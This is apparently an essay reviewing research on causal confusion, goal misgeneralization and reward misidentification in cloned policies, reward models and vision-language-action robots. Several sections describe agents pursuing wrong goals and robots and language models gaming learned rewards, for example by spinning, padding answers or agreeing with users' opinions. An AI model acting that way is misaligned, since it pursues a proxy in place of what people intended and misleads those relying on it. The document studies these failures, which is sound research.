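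The assumption that training selects goals in much the same way as it selects cues is the weak point, but *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) supports it. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape, such as a red cross, then put each agent in new mazes that contained two objects, using 276 different pairs. Nothing in training had determined which of the two objects an agent should prefer. Yet when they fitted a single score to each object for each agent, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. The agents had fairly consistent preferences, and conspicuous features shaped them, much as Puli and colleagues' classifier favored the largest signal.

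It is hard to know in advance which features will be conspicuous to an agent. Brown and Young's agents generally responded more to shape than to color. But an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a yellow line favored color, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. This preference was apparent in the test but not in the agent's training performance.

These were all reinforcement learning agents, which learn from the results of their actions. A cloned policy doesn't learn this way, and it might be a set of habits with no goal to get wrong. The closest thing to a counterexample is a test of Gopher, a DeepMind language model from 2021. Shah and colleagues gave it ten worked examples in which a computer evaluates a sum with exactly two unknown letters, asking the user for the value of each before answering. When given sums with one or three unknowns, Gopher asked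 the right number of questions. When given a sum with no unknowns, 6 + 2, it asked for the value of 6 and answered 8 after the user replied.

The model had learned the task from examples alone, with no reward, and it could still do the arithmetic. In the examples, the computer asked the user a question because it lacked a value. The model asked even when it had every value it needed, as though its goal were to question the user at least once before answering, but a habit of opening with a question explains this just as well. A better test would be to block the usual way of asking and see whether the model finds another.

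Wrong cues and wrong goals may also tend to occur in different systems. Langosco and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization requires both training varied enough to produce robust skills and a substitute goal that happens to fit that training. Many copycats do not meet the first condition, because relying on the wrong cue keeps them from developing the skill. Training that stopped the copying could make them competent enough to pursue a wrong goal. If so, the rate of copycats, whether low or high, would not by itself show whether imitators have wrong goals.

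The critic's estimates depended on a permeable wall, but the agent that the critic had helped to train ran through the wall. Someone who knew which cue the critic relied on would have mispredicted what the agent did. Knowing which feature one part of a system responds to is therefore not enough to tell what the whole system will pursue.

To test directly whether policies that rely on misleading cues are more likely to have learned the wrong goal, researchers could start with many cloned policies that drive or play well unaided. They would check which ones rely on misleading cues, then move them all to settings where the demonstrator's goal and a plausible rival goal require different actions. If the policies that rely on misleading cues pursued the rival goal more often, that would support the inference. If the two faults were unrelated, copycat behavior would be a poor guide to wrong goals.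 Counting existing cases would not answer the question, because Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to fail and say that little can be learned from them about how common such failures are.

### Inferring the goal instead of cloning the choices

One might reply that this problem is specific to cloning. If copying a person's choices doesn't convey their goal, engineers could instead infer what the person values from those choices and build a system that pursues it.

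Shah and colleagues' paper illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary flight-booking assistant. Its user, Alice, likes cheap flights, dislikes flying at night, and above all avoids stops. The assistant looks for weights on cost, stops and night flying that would explain her past bookings. Alice's own weights are −1, −5 and −3, and she twice paid extra for a nonstop flight that happened to leave at night. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 explain both bookings perfectly, though they imply that she enjoys paying more and flying at night. Suppose she is next offered two nonstop flights, a day flight costing 4 and a night flight costing 8. They score −4 and −11 under her own weights but 4 and 10 under the assistant's, so it books the night flight.

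Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this kind of error on simulated robots. Preference-based methods show a person pairs of attempts at a task and ask which is better. A network, the reward model, then learns to give each attempt a score $r$ such that

$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

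If B scores 3 points more than A, the model predicts that the person will prefer B about 95% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains a robot to score as high as it can.

In the first task, Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target. In the others, a robot feeds a patient with a spoon or scratches an itch on a person's arm. Instead of a human judge, a program compared attempts using the known true reward, so the comparisons contained no mistakes. Each reward model learned from 52,326 comparisons. The table gives its accuracy on new comparisons, the score it gave to two trained robots, and how often each robot succeeded.

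| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Score of robot trained on learned reward | Score of robot trained on true reward | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 | 3.4 | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 | 124.0 | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 | 10.3 | 1% | 97% |

The robots trained on the learned rewards did badly at the tasks but earned high learned rewards. In each task, the reward model gave the higher score to the robot that performed worse. The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast. The feeding robot moved the spoon toward the patient's mouth, then continued behind the head. The scratching robot waved the end of its arm in circles near the itch.

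Only the Reacher result is a clear case of relying on a nuisance variable. The arm's rotation speed doesn't affect the true reward, but the learned reward rose slightly with speed, so the robot could raise that reward enormously by spinning. Removing such irrelevant inputs greatly improved its performance. The feeding model misused a relevant input. The spoon was nearly always in front of the face in the training data, so the model could treat "further back" as "closer to the mouth". For itch scratching, neither adding data nor removing irrelevant inputs helped. Performance improved greatly once Tien and colleagues added an input that indicated whether a scratch had occurred, which suggests that the model had been unable to learn what scratching is.

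Tien and colleagues distinguish their finding from goal misgeneralization, in which the agent has the correct reward throughout training and still learns to pursue something else. Their robots pursued a reward that was itself wrong. The distinction matters less to someone who wants a robot to share their goal. The comparisons were all correct, the reward model fitted them, and the robot competently did something the person would hate. Because the designers made the learned reward the robot's goal, we can infer a wrong goal from a wrong cue without any extra assumption. Inferring the goal therefore doesn't resolve the ambiguity about what the person wants, and it adds a system that searches for situations in which the inferred goal is mistaken.

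This approach has an advantage over cloning because the reward model is separate and engineers can examine it before a robot acts on it. Tien and colleagues traced several of the errors by measuring how the score changed with each input. They used a fixed set of comparisons, and suggest that collecting new ones as the robot learns could help.

Chen and colleagues followed this up with six small grid tasks. In some of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. Since successful attempts end with the agent standing still at its destination, a reward model can learn to reward calm water instead of reaching the destination. In one task with lava to avoid, the standard method averaged 8.7 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8. The results varied so widely because only some runs learned to reward the wrong thing. A method that chose more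 informative comparisons averaged 17.7 with a standard deviation of 2.0, although the statistical evidence for its advantage across the tasks was fairly weak.

The same problem affects the reward models that developers use to train language models. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) lists an answer's length and its agreement with the user's opinions among the features that reward models score as if they were quality. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) still treats length and style as open problems, and proposes that a reward model's score should stay the same when only these features change. If padding an answer raises its score, a language model trained on that reward can learn to pad its answers, even if the people whose comparisons trained the reward model never cared about length.

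## Whether more and more varied data closes the gap

The CoinRun agents ignored the coin much less often once it lay in a random place in 2% of their training levels. This suggests a general reply to the argument from copycat policies, which is that imitators learn wrong cues because their recordings are too few or too similar, so developers should collect more, and more varied, recordings.

### Why a false cue should eventually fail

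A nuisance variable tracks the demonstrator's action only under certain conditions. The dashboard lamp normally lights up when the driver brakes, but it stays dark if the bulb has blown, and a faulty switch can light it when nobody is braking. A few hours of driving may include neither fault, but millions of hours from thousands of cars will include both many times, and a policy that follows the lamp gets those frames wrong. Other shallow cues fail in other situations. The driver's own rule about pedestrians holds throughout, so a large enough model can lower its loss by switching to that rule. On this view, the rule that fits all the recordings is the one the driver used.

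One version of the reply, from the online discussion of a 2022 argument by the machine learning researchers Robert Kirk and David Krueger, is based on compression. A model that predicts its data well can store them compactly as a rule and a list of exceptions. A shallow cue gives a short rule but a long list of exceptions. As models grow, they compress better, and fewer strategies can reach that level of compression. The true causal structure is always one of them, so training should eventually discard the shallow cues.

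In an invented example, a rule based on the lamp is wrong in 1 frame out of 100, and recording those exceptions takes about 0.081 bits per frame. A rule based on pedestrians makes no errors but takes 10,000 more bits to write down, since a person is harder to recognize than a lamp. The lamp rule with its exceptions is more compact up to about 124,000 frames, which is less than two hours of video at 20 frames per second. Beyond that, the pedestrian rule is more compact, and the difference grows with every hour of video.

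The result depends on the pedestrian rule making no errors. The imitator that misreads the traffic light has more exceptions to store than the copycat, so more recordings of the same kind would not help it. Compression favors learning the true cause, but it does not favor dropping a false cue that still adds information, as the previous action does in that case. Another participant in the discussion expected large models to learn both the true cause and the false cue.

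The best experimental support for the reply comes from video games. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to imitate human players using more than 8,300 hours of recordings, or about 600 million image-action pairs. The policy receives its previous actions as an input, which is the setup that usually produces copycats, and it showed pronounced causal confusion when trained on little data. The confusion declined substantially once they added data and a separate module for turning the network's output into key presses and mouse movements. In a small artificial task, where they could rigorously measure reliance on the true causes, more data and deeper networks both increased that reliance. A rougher measure showed the same trend in game-playing models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

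In just under 1% of these recordings, a person took over from a policy that had got stuck, so this portion shows how to leave situations that good players seldom enter. In Codevilla and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, more data led to more inertia failures. Whether more data helps seems to depend on what the added data contains.

### Kirk and Krueger's argument

Kirk and Krueger argued that no amount of pooled data is enough if something relevant is missing from all of it. They were criticizing the usual way of training large models, which minimizes the average error over a fixed collection of data. *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence*, an online exchange with them, quotes their main example. ("OOD" means "out-of-distribution", or unlike the training data.) A model predicts whether a person will buy ice cream based on whether they are wearing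 shorts. The weather influences both, but the data do not record it. In their figures, 90% of people in shorts buy ice cream when it is sunny, and 25% when it is not.

Let $X = 1$ mean that the person wears shorts, $Y = 1$ that the person buys ice cream, and let $Z$ be the weather. Then

$$P(Y{=}1 \mid X{=}1) = \sum_z P(Y{=}1 \mid X{=}1, Z{=}z)\, P(Z{=}z \mid X{=}1)$$

The first factor in the sum is the same everywhere, but the second differs between places because some get more sun. A model that cannot observe $Z$ learns the left side, which is an average over the places the collection covers.

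Suppose that 9 in 10 people in shorts buy ice cream in a sunny town, and 2 in 10 in a cloudy one. A developer pools equal numbers of people in shorts from the two towns. The model learns

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.55$$

which is wrong in both. Training has worked as intended, since no other single number has a lower average loss. A million more records in the same proportions would leave the estimate at 0.55. If the developer added records from the sunny town until they made up nine-tenths of the total, the estimate would rise to 0.83, which is nearly right for the sunny town and much worse for the cloudy one. It also isn't enough to include records from the town where the model will work, because the other town's records still pull the average away.

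An imitator can average together demonstrators who behave differently. If drivers in one city go through 90% of yellow lights and drivers in another go through 20%, a clone trained equally on both that cannot tell the cities apart goes through 55% everywhere. That rate matches neither city, and the clone has missed whatever made them differ.

Kirk and Krueger add that developers use such models to act as well as to predict. Even the correct local figure can lead to a bad decision. A vendor in the sunny town who knows that 9 in 10 people in shorts buy ice cream might hand out free shorts. The vendor needs to know $P(Y{=}1 \mid do(X{=}1))$, and Kirk and Krueger expect shorts to have little effect on sales, or even a negative one, because people in shorts are already cooler. A model's own actions also create situations that its training data lack, as the copycat's do at the green light.

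The argument is adapted from a remark in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), which also reports a relevant experiment. A network sorts handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). In one group of training images, 80% of the green digits are labeled high. In another group 90% are, and in the test images only 10% are. By design, a digit's shape allows at most 75% accuracy, so color is the better cue in training. A network trained in the ordinary way on the pooled images was 87.4% accurate in training and 17.1% accurate in the test.

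The paper's own method also uses a label that identifies each image's group. It minimizes

$$\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(\mathcal{R}_1, \ldots, \mathcal{R}_m) + \sum_{e=1}^{m} \mathcal{R}_e$$

where $\mathcal{R}_e$ is the loss on group $e$ and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. A rule that follows color is right 80% of the time in one group and 90% in the other, so its losses differ and it incurs the penalty. A rule that follows shape does equally well in both. With this method, accuracy was 71.5% in training and 68.7% in the test.

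Kirk and Krueger accept that group labels offer a way around their argument, but doubt that developers of large models will have suitable ones. Having labels doesn't reliably help either. On four standard benchmarks, with settings chosen using only the training groups, the method that uses them did about as well as ordinary training. On one of these benchmarks, a version of the colored digits, the two scored 52.1% and 52.0%.

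### When the missing variable leaves traces

The critic in the online exchange objected that a deep network can work with variables that nobody recorded. If shorts, sunscreen and ice cream tend to occur together, the network can form an internal variable for whatever they have in common. Kirk and Krueger replied that the network could form such a variable but could not determine whether it was the right one without group labels or interventions. The critic's example was Gregor Mendel, who worked out the factors behind heredity without observing them. Kirk and Krueger answered that Mendel had to intervene by choosing which plants to cross.

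The critic has a good case as far as prediction goes. The network only needs to pick up something that varies with the hidden variable, the weather, and training rewards it for doing so. In the example of the two towns, telling them apart would cut the average loss from 0.69 to 0.41. Suppose the model's input includes the last three people in shorts from the same town, all of whom bought ice cream. The odds that the town is the sunny one are then $(0.9/0.2)^3$, or about 91 to 1, and the prediction rises to 0.89 from 0.55, which is the best possible for a model given only the shorts. A long document or a few minutes of driving video usually contains many more clues, such as place names or road signs.

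Clues of this kind can still fail in a new place. Sunglasses may indicate a hot day in both towns but not at a ski resort. Clues also mislead a model that produced them. If the vendor's model has just given away three ice creams, three people holding cones are no evidence of sunshine. The imitator in the lever game made this mistake when it treated its own first pull as the demonstrator's.

Kirk and Krueger's answer is more convincing for decisions. A model that infers the weather can compare people with and without shorts on equally sunny days, and may find that the shorts make no difference. But this comparison gives the effect of shorts only if nothing else hidden influences both clothing and purchases. Being on holiday might well influence both, and we can't rule that out from the records alone.

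### Variety that leaves the cue in place

Open X-Embodiment, a collection of robot recordings pooled from many projects, contains more than a million episodes. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three policies trained on it. When instructed in a simulator to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently went to pick up a can of Coke instead. The collection includes both tasks, but the spoon comes from one project and the Coke can from another. The policies had presumably learned to choose a task based on how the scene looked and to ignore the instruction.

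Xing and colleagues call such a collection fragmented. Each project had its own rooms, camera positions and short list of tasks, so the collection as a whole varies a great deal while each part of it varies little. The camera angle then reveals which project a recording comes from, and the project narrows down the task. For two equally large parts that have no camera angles and no tasks in common, Xing and colleagues derive a measure of how closely angle and task are linked, on a scale from 0 to 1:

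$$\bar{I} = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

$C$ is the total variety of angles and tasks within the two parts, measured in bits. If each part has one angle and one task, $C$ is 0 and the measure is 1. If each part has four equally common angles and four equally common tasks, $C$ is 8 and the measure falls to 1/3.

That fall offers only limited reassurance, because the measure is a ratio. The angle still shows which part a recording comes from, so it gives exactly one bit of information about the task, however many angles each part contains. Adding variety within the parts lowers the ratio by increasing the total there is to learn, but only overlap between the parts can reduce the information the angle gives about the task.

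Xing and colleagues trained policies for a simulated arm on data that paired one range of camera angles with one set of object positions, and a second range with a second set. They then tested the policies on the opposite pairings. The policies relied less on the camera angle when each part of the training data covered a wider range, and when the gap between the parts was smaller. But more variety could also do harm. When the number of angles rose from 2 to 10 by giving every task its own, one model's success on the opposite pairings fell to zero. Each angle now identified a single task, whereas each of the original two had been shared by several tasks.

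They repeated the basic test on a real arm controlled by $\pi_0$, a robot model built on a pretrained network. At first, the training data showed one object from one camera and a second object from another. The table gives the results when the robot had to fetch an object seen from the camera that hadn't shown it in training. People scored how much the robot followed the camera angle instead of the instruction, with 0 being best.

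| Training data | Reliance on camera angle | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, each seen from one camera | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The same, plus a third object seen from both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| The same two objects, plus artificial images from the other camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Adding the third object had a large effect even though nobody filmed the first two again. Each of those two still appeared from only one camera, but from either camera the robot might now have to fetch one of two objects. The camera angle therefore no longer determined which object to fetch, and the policy had to use the instruction. Xing and colleagues have not shown that such additions would work on a collection as large as Open X-Embodiment, and they do not know which false cues the policies trained on it follow.

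Likewise, recordings from forty new cities would not show that a working brake lamp is a false cue for when to brake, but an hour of recordings with someone switching the lamp on and off at random would.

### How rare is too rare

The theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues implies that even situations that expose a false rule may be too rare to affect training. They also measured how rare these situations can be. They used reinforcement learning to train agents in randomly generated mazes, a method called domain randomization. In one kind of maze, a simulated mouse earned a point for reaching a piece of cheese, which was usually in the top left corner. In another, the cheese was usually on a dish. In a third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key made sense, but the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests.

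The agents trained on random levels kept going for the corner, or for surplus keys, until about 10% of the levels distinguished the intended goal from the substitute. In the task with cheese on a dish, about 1% was enough. The maze walls varied widely, but that variation almost never affected whether going to the corner worked as well as going to the cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this with methods that choose training levels by the agent's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible score. For a policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$,

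$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta)$$

where $V$ is the expected score. An agent that always runs to the corner has a low average regret if the cheese is rarely anywhere else. A program that looks for levels with high regret will keep returning to those rare levels until the agent learns to go to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable, its score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best on any mixture of the available levels. In the experiment with the corner, every regret-based method produced agents that went for the cheese when only 1% of the original levels separated the goals.

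The methods worked less well when they had to estimate the best possible score. One estimate was the highest score any agent had achieved on the level. In the maze with keys, agents seldom did well by chance where chests were scarce, so this estimate was probably too low on the levels that mattered. The most flexible method did worse than random sampling in that maze. When the researchers supplied the exact best score, that method avoided the wrong goal in all three mazes, even when only 1 level in 100,000 separated the goals. If no level separated the goals and the program could not create one, the method had no such level to select.

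A cloned policy has no score from which to calculate regret. To use a similar method, developers would need to know what the demonstrator would have done in each selected situation.

### What a robust agent must have learned

Suppose developers somehow trained an agent that coped with every change in its surroundings. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that such an agent must have learned what causes what. Their agent makes a single decision after observing part of its environment, and receives a utility $U$ that depends on the decision and the environment. An experimenter changes the environment by local interventions, which alter a variable without regard to the others, for instance by fixing its value or shifting it by a set amount. The agent knows which change, $\sigma$, has taken place. The theorem requires that for every such change, and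 every random mixture of them, the agent's policy $\pi_\sigma$ comes close to the best one, $\pi^*_\sigma$:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \delta$$

In almost all environments, an observer can then use the agent's decisions alone to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences $U$. For small $\delta$, the errors in that model are at most proportional to $\delta$, and the model is exact when $\delta$ is zero.

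The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its decision. In an invented example, an agent scores 1 for correctly predicting whether a lawn is wet. The experimenter tells it that with probability $q$ someone has turned on the sprinkler, and that otherwise someone has covered the lawn and kept it dry. If a running sprinkler wets the lawn with probability $p$, the lawn is wet with probability $qp$, and the best prediction changes from "dry" to "wet" when $qp$ passes 0.5. An observer who sees the agent switch at $q = 0.625$ can work out that $p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8$. An agent with a wrong estimate of $p$ would switch at the wrong point and lose utility.

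This supports the hope that training on enough variety leads to causal understanding, but the theorem shows only that a robust agent must have learned a causal model. It doesn't show that varied data makes an agent robust. Richens and Everitt stress that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not identify. If the records from the two towns don't settle whether shorts lead people to buy ice cream, no method of training on those records alone can guarantee an agent that responds well to every intervention on shorts.

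The assumptions are also demanding. The agent must cope with interventions on every relevant variable, including those it cannot observe. An agent that copes with only some of them may have learned only part of the causal model. The agent's decision must also not affect the parts of the environment on which its utility depends. This excludes driving, where braking changes what happens to the pedestrian. Richens and Everitt expected that others could relax this second condition, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that extends the result to such tasks.

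### Learning to experiment from recordings

Recordings can reveal more about causes if the demonstrator ran experiments. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. Their demonstrator was a program facing five variables whose causal links changed in every episode. It first set each variable in turn and observed the effect on the others. It then received an instruction to maximize one variable and chose the best intervention. The imitator learned by behavioral cloning alone.

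D never influenced E in the training data, even indirectly, but in the test the strongest influence on E ran through D. The imitator experimented, discovered the link and used it when instructed to maximize E, earning close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the demonstrator's strategy better than simple correlations or rules of thumb, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value. In a second experiment with ten variables, it learned to test only the five that a cue marked as relevant, including in combinations it had never seen.

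This qualifies Kirk and Krueger's claim that a model needs interventions to identify a hidden cause. A follow-up test confirmed that the imitator could not identify the cause by observing alone, but it had learned how to intervene from recordings of someone else doing so. In the sunny town, a model with this skill could give shorts to a random half of passers-by and compare sales.

Lampinen and colleagues gave the imitator unlimited demonstrations by a nearly perfect demonstrator and time to experiment before anything was at stake, and the systems it studied were small and had no feedback loops. They do not claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, or that hidden common causes stop being a problem. Ordinary driving data meet few of the conditions in their experiments, since careful drivers don't test what happens if they ignore a red light. Text from the internet contains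 many more experiments, in scientific articles and in accounts of people debugging programs.

### What varied data leaves open about goals

The imitator in that experiment also came close to sharing a goal in the looser sense. It pursued the outcome the demonstrator would have pursued, by a route that no recording showed. This is better evidence of a shared goal than a close match on recordings, and the imitator was trained only by cloning. But the goal was an input, given anew in each episode. And because the demonstrator was nearly perfect, an imitator that aimed to maximize E would have behaved almost exactly like one that aimed to do whatever the demonstrator would do.

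An accurate causal model does not determine an agent's goal. Richens and Everitt fix the utility function in advance in their theorem, and they also show that an agent with an accurate causal model can use it to pursue any other objective that depends on the same variables. A driver who knows exactly how rain lengthens braking distances can use that knowledge to avoid hitting pedestrians or to frighten them. In their exchange with the critic, who thought causal confusion was mainly a capability problem, Kirk and Krueger said that a truly general AI would almost by definition not be causally confused. Even if they are right, such an AI could still have the wrong goal.

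More varied recordings would eliminate some of the five imagined drivers. Recordings with faulty lamps would rule out the lamp driver, and recordings with fallen pedestrians would rule out the shape driver. The protector and the matcher would both remain until the recordings included the fog in which the demonstrator overlooks a pedestrian and drives on. Of the two, only the matcher predicts that action correctly, so it has the lower cloning loss.

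Unlimited data covering every circumstance would let cloning recover the demonstrator's rule, but that rule includes the demonstrator's mistakes. Developers could leave the mistakes out, but they would first have to know what the demonstrator was trying to do. Yue and colleagues faced a mild form of this problem when they used a commercial model to add instructions to their game recordings. They note that this requires inferring what the player intended, and that the same behavior can fit more than one intention.

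## Whether pretrained models learn the demonstrator's reasons

An imitator trained from scratch has only the recordings from which to learn that pedestrians matter and brake lamps don't. Many robot policies now start with far more knowledge. Engineers build a vision-language-action model, for example, by taking a model pretrained on images and text and training it, usually by cloning, to output robot actions. The pretrained model has already learned what a spoon looks like and what people mean by "put the spoon on the towel". One could therefore also reply to the argument from copycat policies that an imitator that already understands the scene and the request will connect the demonstrator's actions to those rather than to the camera angle.

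The demonstrator's reason is unusually easy to state in this setting. The operator moved the robot's arm to the left because someone had asked for the spoon, which was on the left. For the reply to work, the pretrained model must represent that reason, that is, which object the request names and where it is. Training on demonstrations must connect this representation to the arm, and the finished policy must still act on it when the spoon is somewhere new. A policy that fetches the wrong object has failed at one of these points, but its behavior alone doesn't show which.

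### What it costs to ignore the instruction

An imitator trained on robot recordings has little need to read the instructions. Each recording may contain hundreds of images but has only one instruction, and the scene often reveals the task. If a drawer is in view, for example, the task is probably to open or close it. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound from these properties of the data.

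Let $V$ be the scene, $L$ the instruction and $A$ the demonstrator's action. $H(L \mid V)$ is the uncertainty about the instruction, in bits, that remains for someone who has seen the scene. The lowest average cloning loss that a policy can reach equals the uncertainty about the action given what the policy observes. That is $H(A \mid V, L)$ for a policy that uses both inputs and $H(A \mid V)$ for one that ignores the instruction. The gap between the two is

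$$H(A \mid V) - H(A \mid V, L) = H(L \mid V) - H(L \mid V, A) \le H(L \mid V)$$

The equality holds because, for a given scene, the instruction reveals exactly as much about the action as the action reveals about the instruction. The inequality holds because uncertainty about the instruction can't be negative. So if $H(L \mid V)$ is at most $e$, ignoring the instruction raises the lowest achievable loss by at most $e$.

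An uncertainty of $e = 0.05$ bits corresponds to a scene where the operator receives the usual instruction about 177 times in 178 and a different one once. A policy that never reads the instruction then loses at most 0.05 bits per action, or about 0.035 in the natural-logarithm units of the cloning loss. The probability it typically gives to the demonstrator's action therefore falls by at most 3.4%, for example from 0.50 to 0.483.

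Even when a scene suits several tasks, the instruction may add little to the policy's ability to predict actions. Suppose the scene suits ten equally common tasks, which is 3.3 bits of uncertainty, and each recording contains 200 actions. If the policy's input includes the arm's past movements, the first few reveal the task, much as a driver's last action reveals the next one. The instruction can then reduce uncertainty about the actions by at most 3.3 bits over the whole recording, or about 0.017 bits per action. Nearly all of that reduction comes at the start, before the arm's movements have revealed the task.

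The bound limits how much a policy can gain by reading the instruction, but it doesn't determine which policy training finds. It therefore doesn't support Xu and colleagues' conclusion that training ends in a policy that ignores the instruction. They add that such a policy is simpler, which is plausible for a network that has to learn to read from the recordings, but less so for one that could already read.

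*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) restates the bound and measures how well a policy performs without the instruction. The researchers trained one policy in the ordinary way and another on images alone, using LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each policy succeeded.

| Group of tasks | Images only | Images and instruction |
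|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2 | 97.8 |
| Object | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| Long | 86.0 | 92.0 |
| Goal | 9.8 | 97.4 |

In the first three groups, each scene has one task. In the Goal group, the same scene has several tasks, such as putting the bowl in the drawer or on the stove. There, the policy without instructions does about as well as guessing among the group's ten tasks.

A success rate above 90% on the Object group is therefore no evidence that a policy understands requests, but these figures don't show that ordinary policies ignore requests either. The policy that received instructions scored 97.4% on the Goal group, which it could not have done without using the words. When Lian and colleagues trained on large collections of real recordings and tested in a simulator that looks quite different, the policy without instructions almost never succeeded, while the ordinary policy succeeded in 55.2%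 of trials. The ordinary policy had evidently learned something from the instructions, although Lian and colleagues take the other policy's failure as their main evidence that policies learn to do without language.

### Cues that contradict the instruction

To find out whether a policy follows the scene or the request, an experimenter has to test it where the two call for different tasks. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, using the swapped-camera design of Xing and colleagues. They trained policies on two LIBERO tasks, each with its own camera position, and then swapped the positions for testing. A policy that follows the camera position does the wrong task after the swap.

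When the camera angles differed most, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$, two policies from the same family, attempted the wrong task in 99% and 100% of the swapped trials and never completed the right one. They succeeded about two-thirds of the time on the training pairings. SmolVLA, a much smaller policy, never attempted the wrong task, but it completed the right one in only 10% of trials. All three learned from the same recordings, so the difference came from their design or earlier training.

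Using a pretrained model that was better at general image and text tasks did not, by itself, make the arm follow verbal instructions. Gerigk and colleagues replaced the pretrained part of SmolVLA with other models. Qwen2.5-VL had the highest average score on general tests of images and text among the models they used, but the resulting policy seldom succeeded and often followed the camera. PaliGemma, the model inside $\pi_0$, produced the most susceptible variant.

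The same paper looks inside the networks. For any input, the part of the network that produces actions computes a long list of numbers, $h$. The researchers averaged these lists for each of the two training pairings. In a swapped trial, one average, $c_{\text{task}}$, comes from the pairing with the same instruction, and the other, $c_{\text{cue}}$, from the pairing with the same camera position. Their measure is

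$$m = \frac{\lVert h - c_{\text{task}} \rVert - \lVert h - c_{\text{cue}} \rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}} - c_{\text{cue}} \rVert}$$

This measure is positive when the network's state is closer to the task associated with the camera than to the instructed task, and negative when the reverse is true. Policies with higher values generally did the wrong task more often (a rank correlation of 0.83 across 21 combinations of policy and camera difference).

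They then blocked the action part's access to the image or to the instruction, one layer at a time. Image information pushed the state toward the camera's task in the early layers. In SmolVLA, the instruction pulled it back in later layers. In the susceptible policies, this pull was weak or in the wrong direction.

As a remedy, Gerigk and colleagues added a small classifier to identify the task from the image features, and altered those features during training so that the classifier kept failing. They call this "task scrubbing". The table shows its effect, averaged over three training runs.

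| Policy | Right task in swapped trials, before | After | Wrong task in swapped trials, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| MiniVLA | 0% | 26% | 100% | 0% |
| $\pi_0$ | 0% | 48% | 99% | 0% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 0% | 28% | 100% | 28% |

For $\pi_{0.5}$, the average combines two runs that lost the habit with a third that kept about 90% of it. The method needs a label for each task, and the researchers chose its strength using results on swapped trials, which requires already knowing the misleading cue.

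After training, a new classifier could still identify the task from the scrubbed policies' image features, even though this misleading cue no longer determined what the arm did. So finding a feature in a network, such as a brake lamp or a pedestrian, does not show that the network relies on it. Measuring how much each input influences the network is not enough either. When the researchers penalized $\pi_0$ for drawing on the image, instructions accounted for over 90% of the measured influence, but the policy still attempted the wrong task in 68% of swapped trials.

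### Words that work as triggers

A policy can also respond to an instruction without interpreting it as the demonstrator did. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a simulated coffee-making task in which the robot must pick one of two objects, identified by position or color. The test used new combinations of layouts and instructions, with only objects and places that appeared in training. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each policy grasped the right object.

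| Policy | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 65 | 50 | 70 | 35 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Being-H0.5 | 100 | 30 | 95 | 45 |

A policy that ignored the color word would grasp the same object every time and average 50% success across the "red" and "blue" instructions. GR00T-N1.6 averaged 5%, so the word controlled its arm. In training, "red" had accompanied a downward movement, and the policy still moved down when given "red", even though the red object was now on top. Being-H0.5 instead mostly took the upper object, which was the red one in the color tests.

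Another task in the paper was packing a fast-food order. The policies learned to pack a burger and then either fries or a drink. They succeeded 40% to 75% of the time on these orders, but 0% to 15% of the time when instructed to pack fries and then a drink, because they tended to start with the burger anyway. In a variation, training always began with two burgers on the table and the operator packed one, so fries always came next when one burger was left. When the policies started with only one burger on the table, they skipped it and reached for the fries.

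That is a copycat's mistake, made by a policy built on a large pretrained model. The policy packed fries because it saw one burger, whereas the operator had packed them because the burger was already in the order. But when the researchers replaced a red apple with a red block, $\pi_{0.5}$ correctly left the block alone in 85% of trials, though on a cluttered desk it too grabbed things it shouldn't have.

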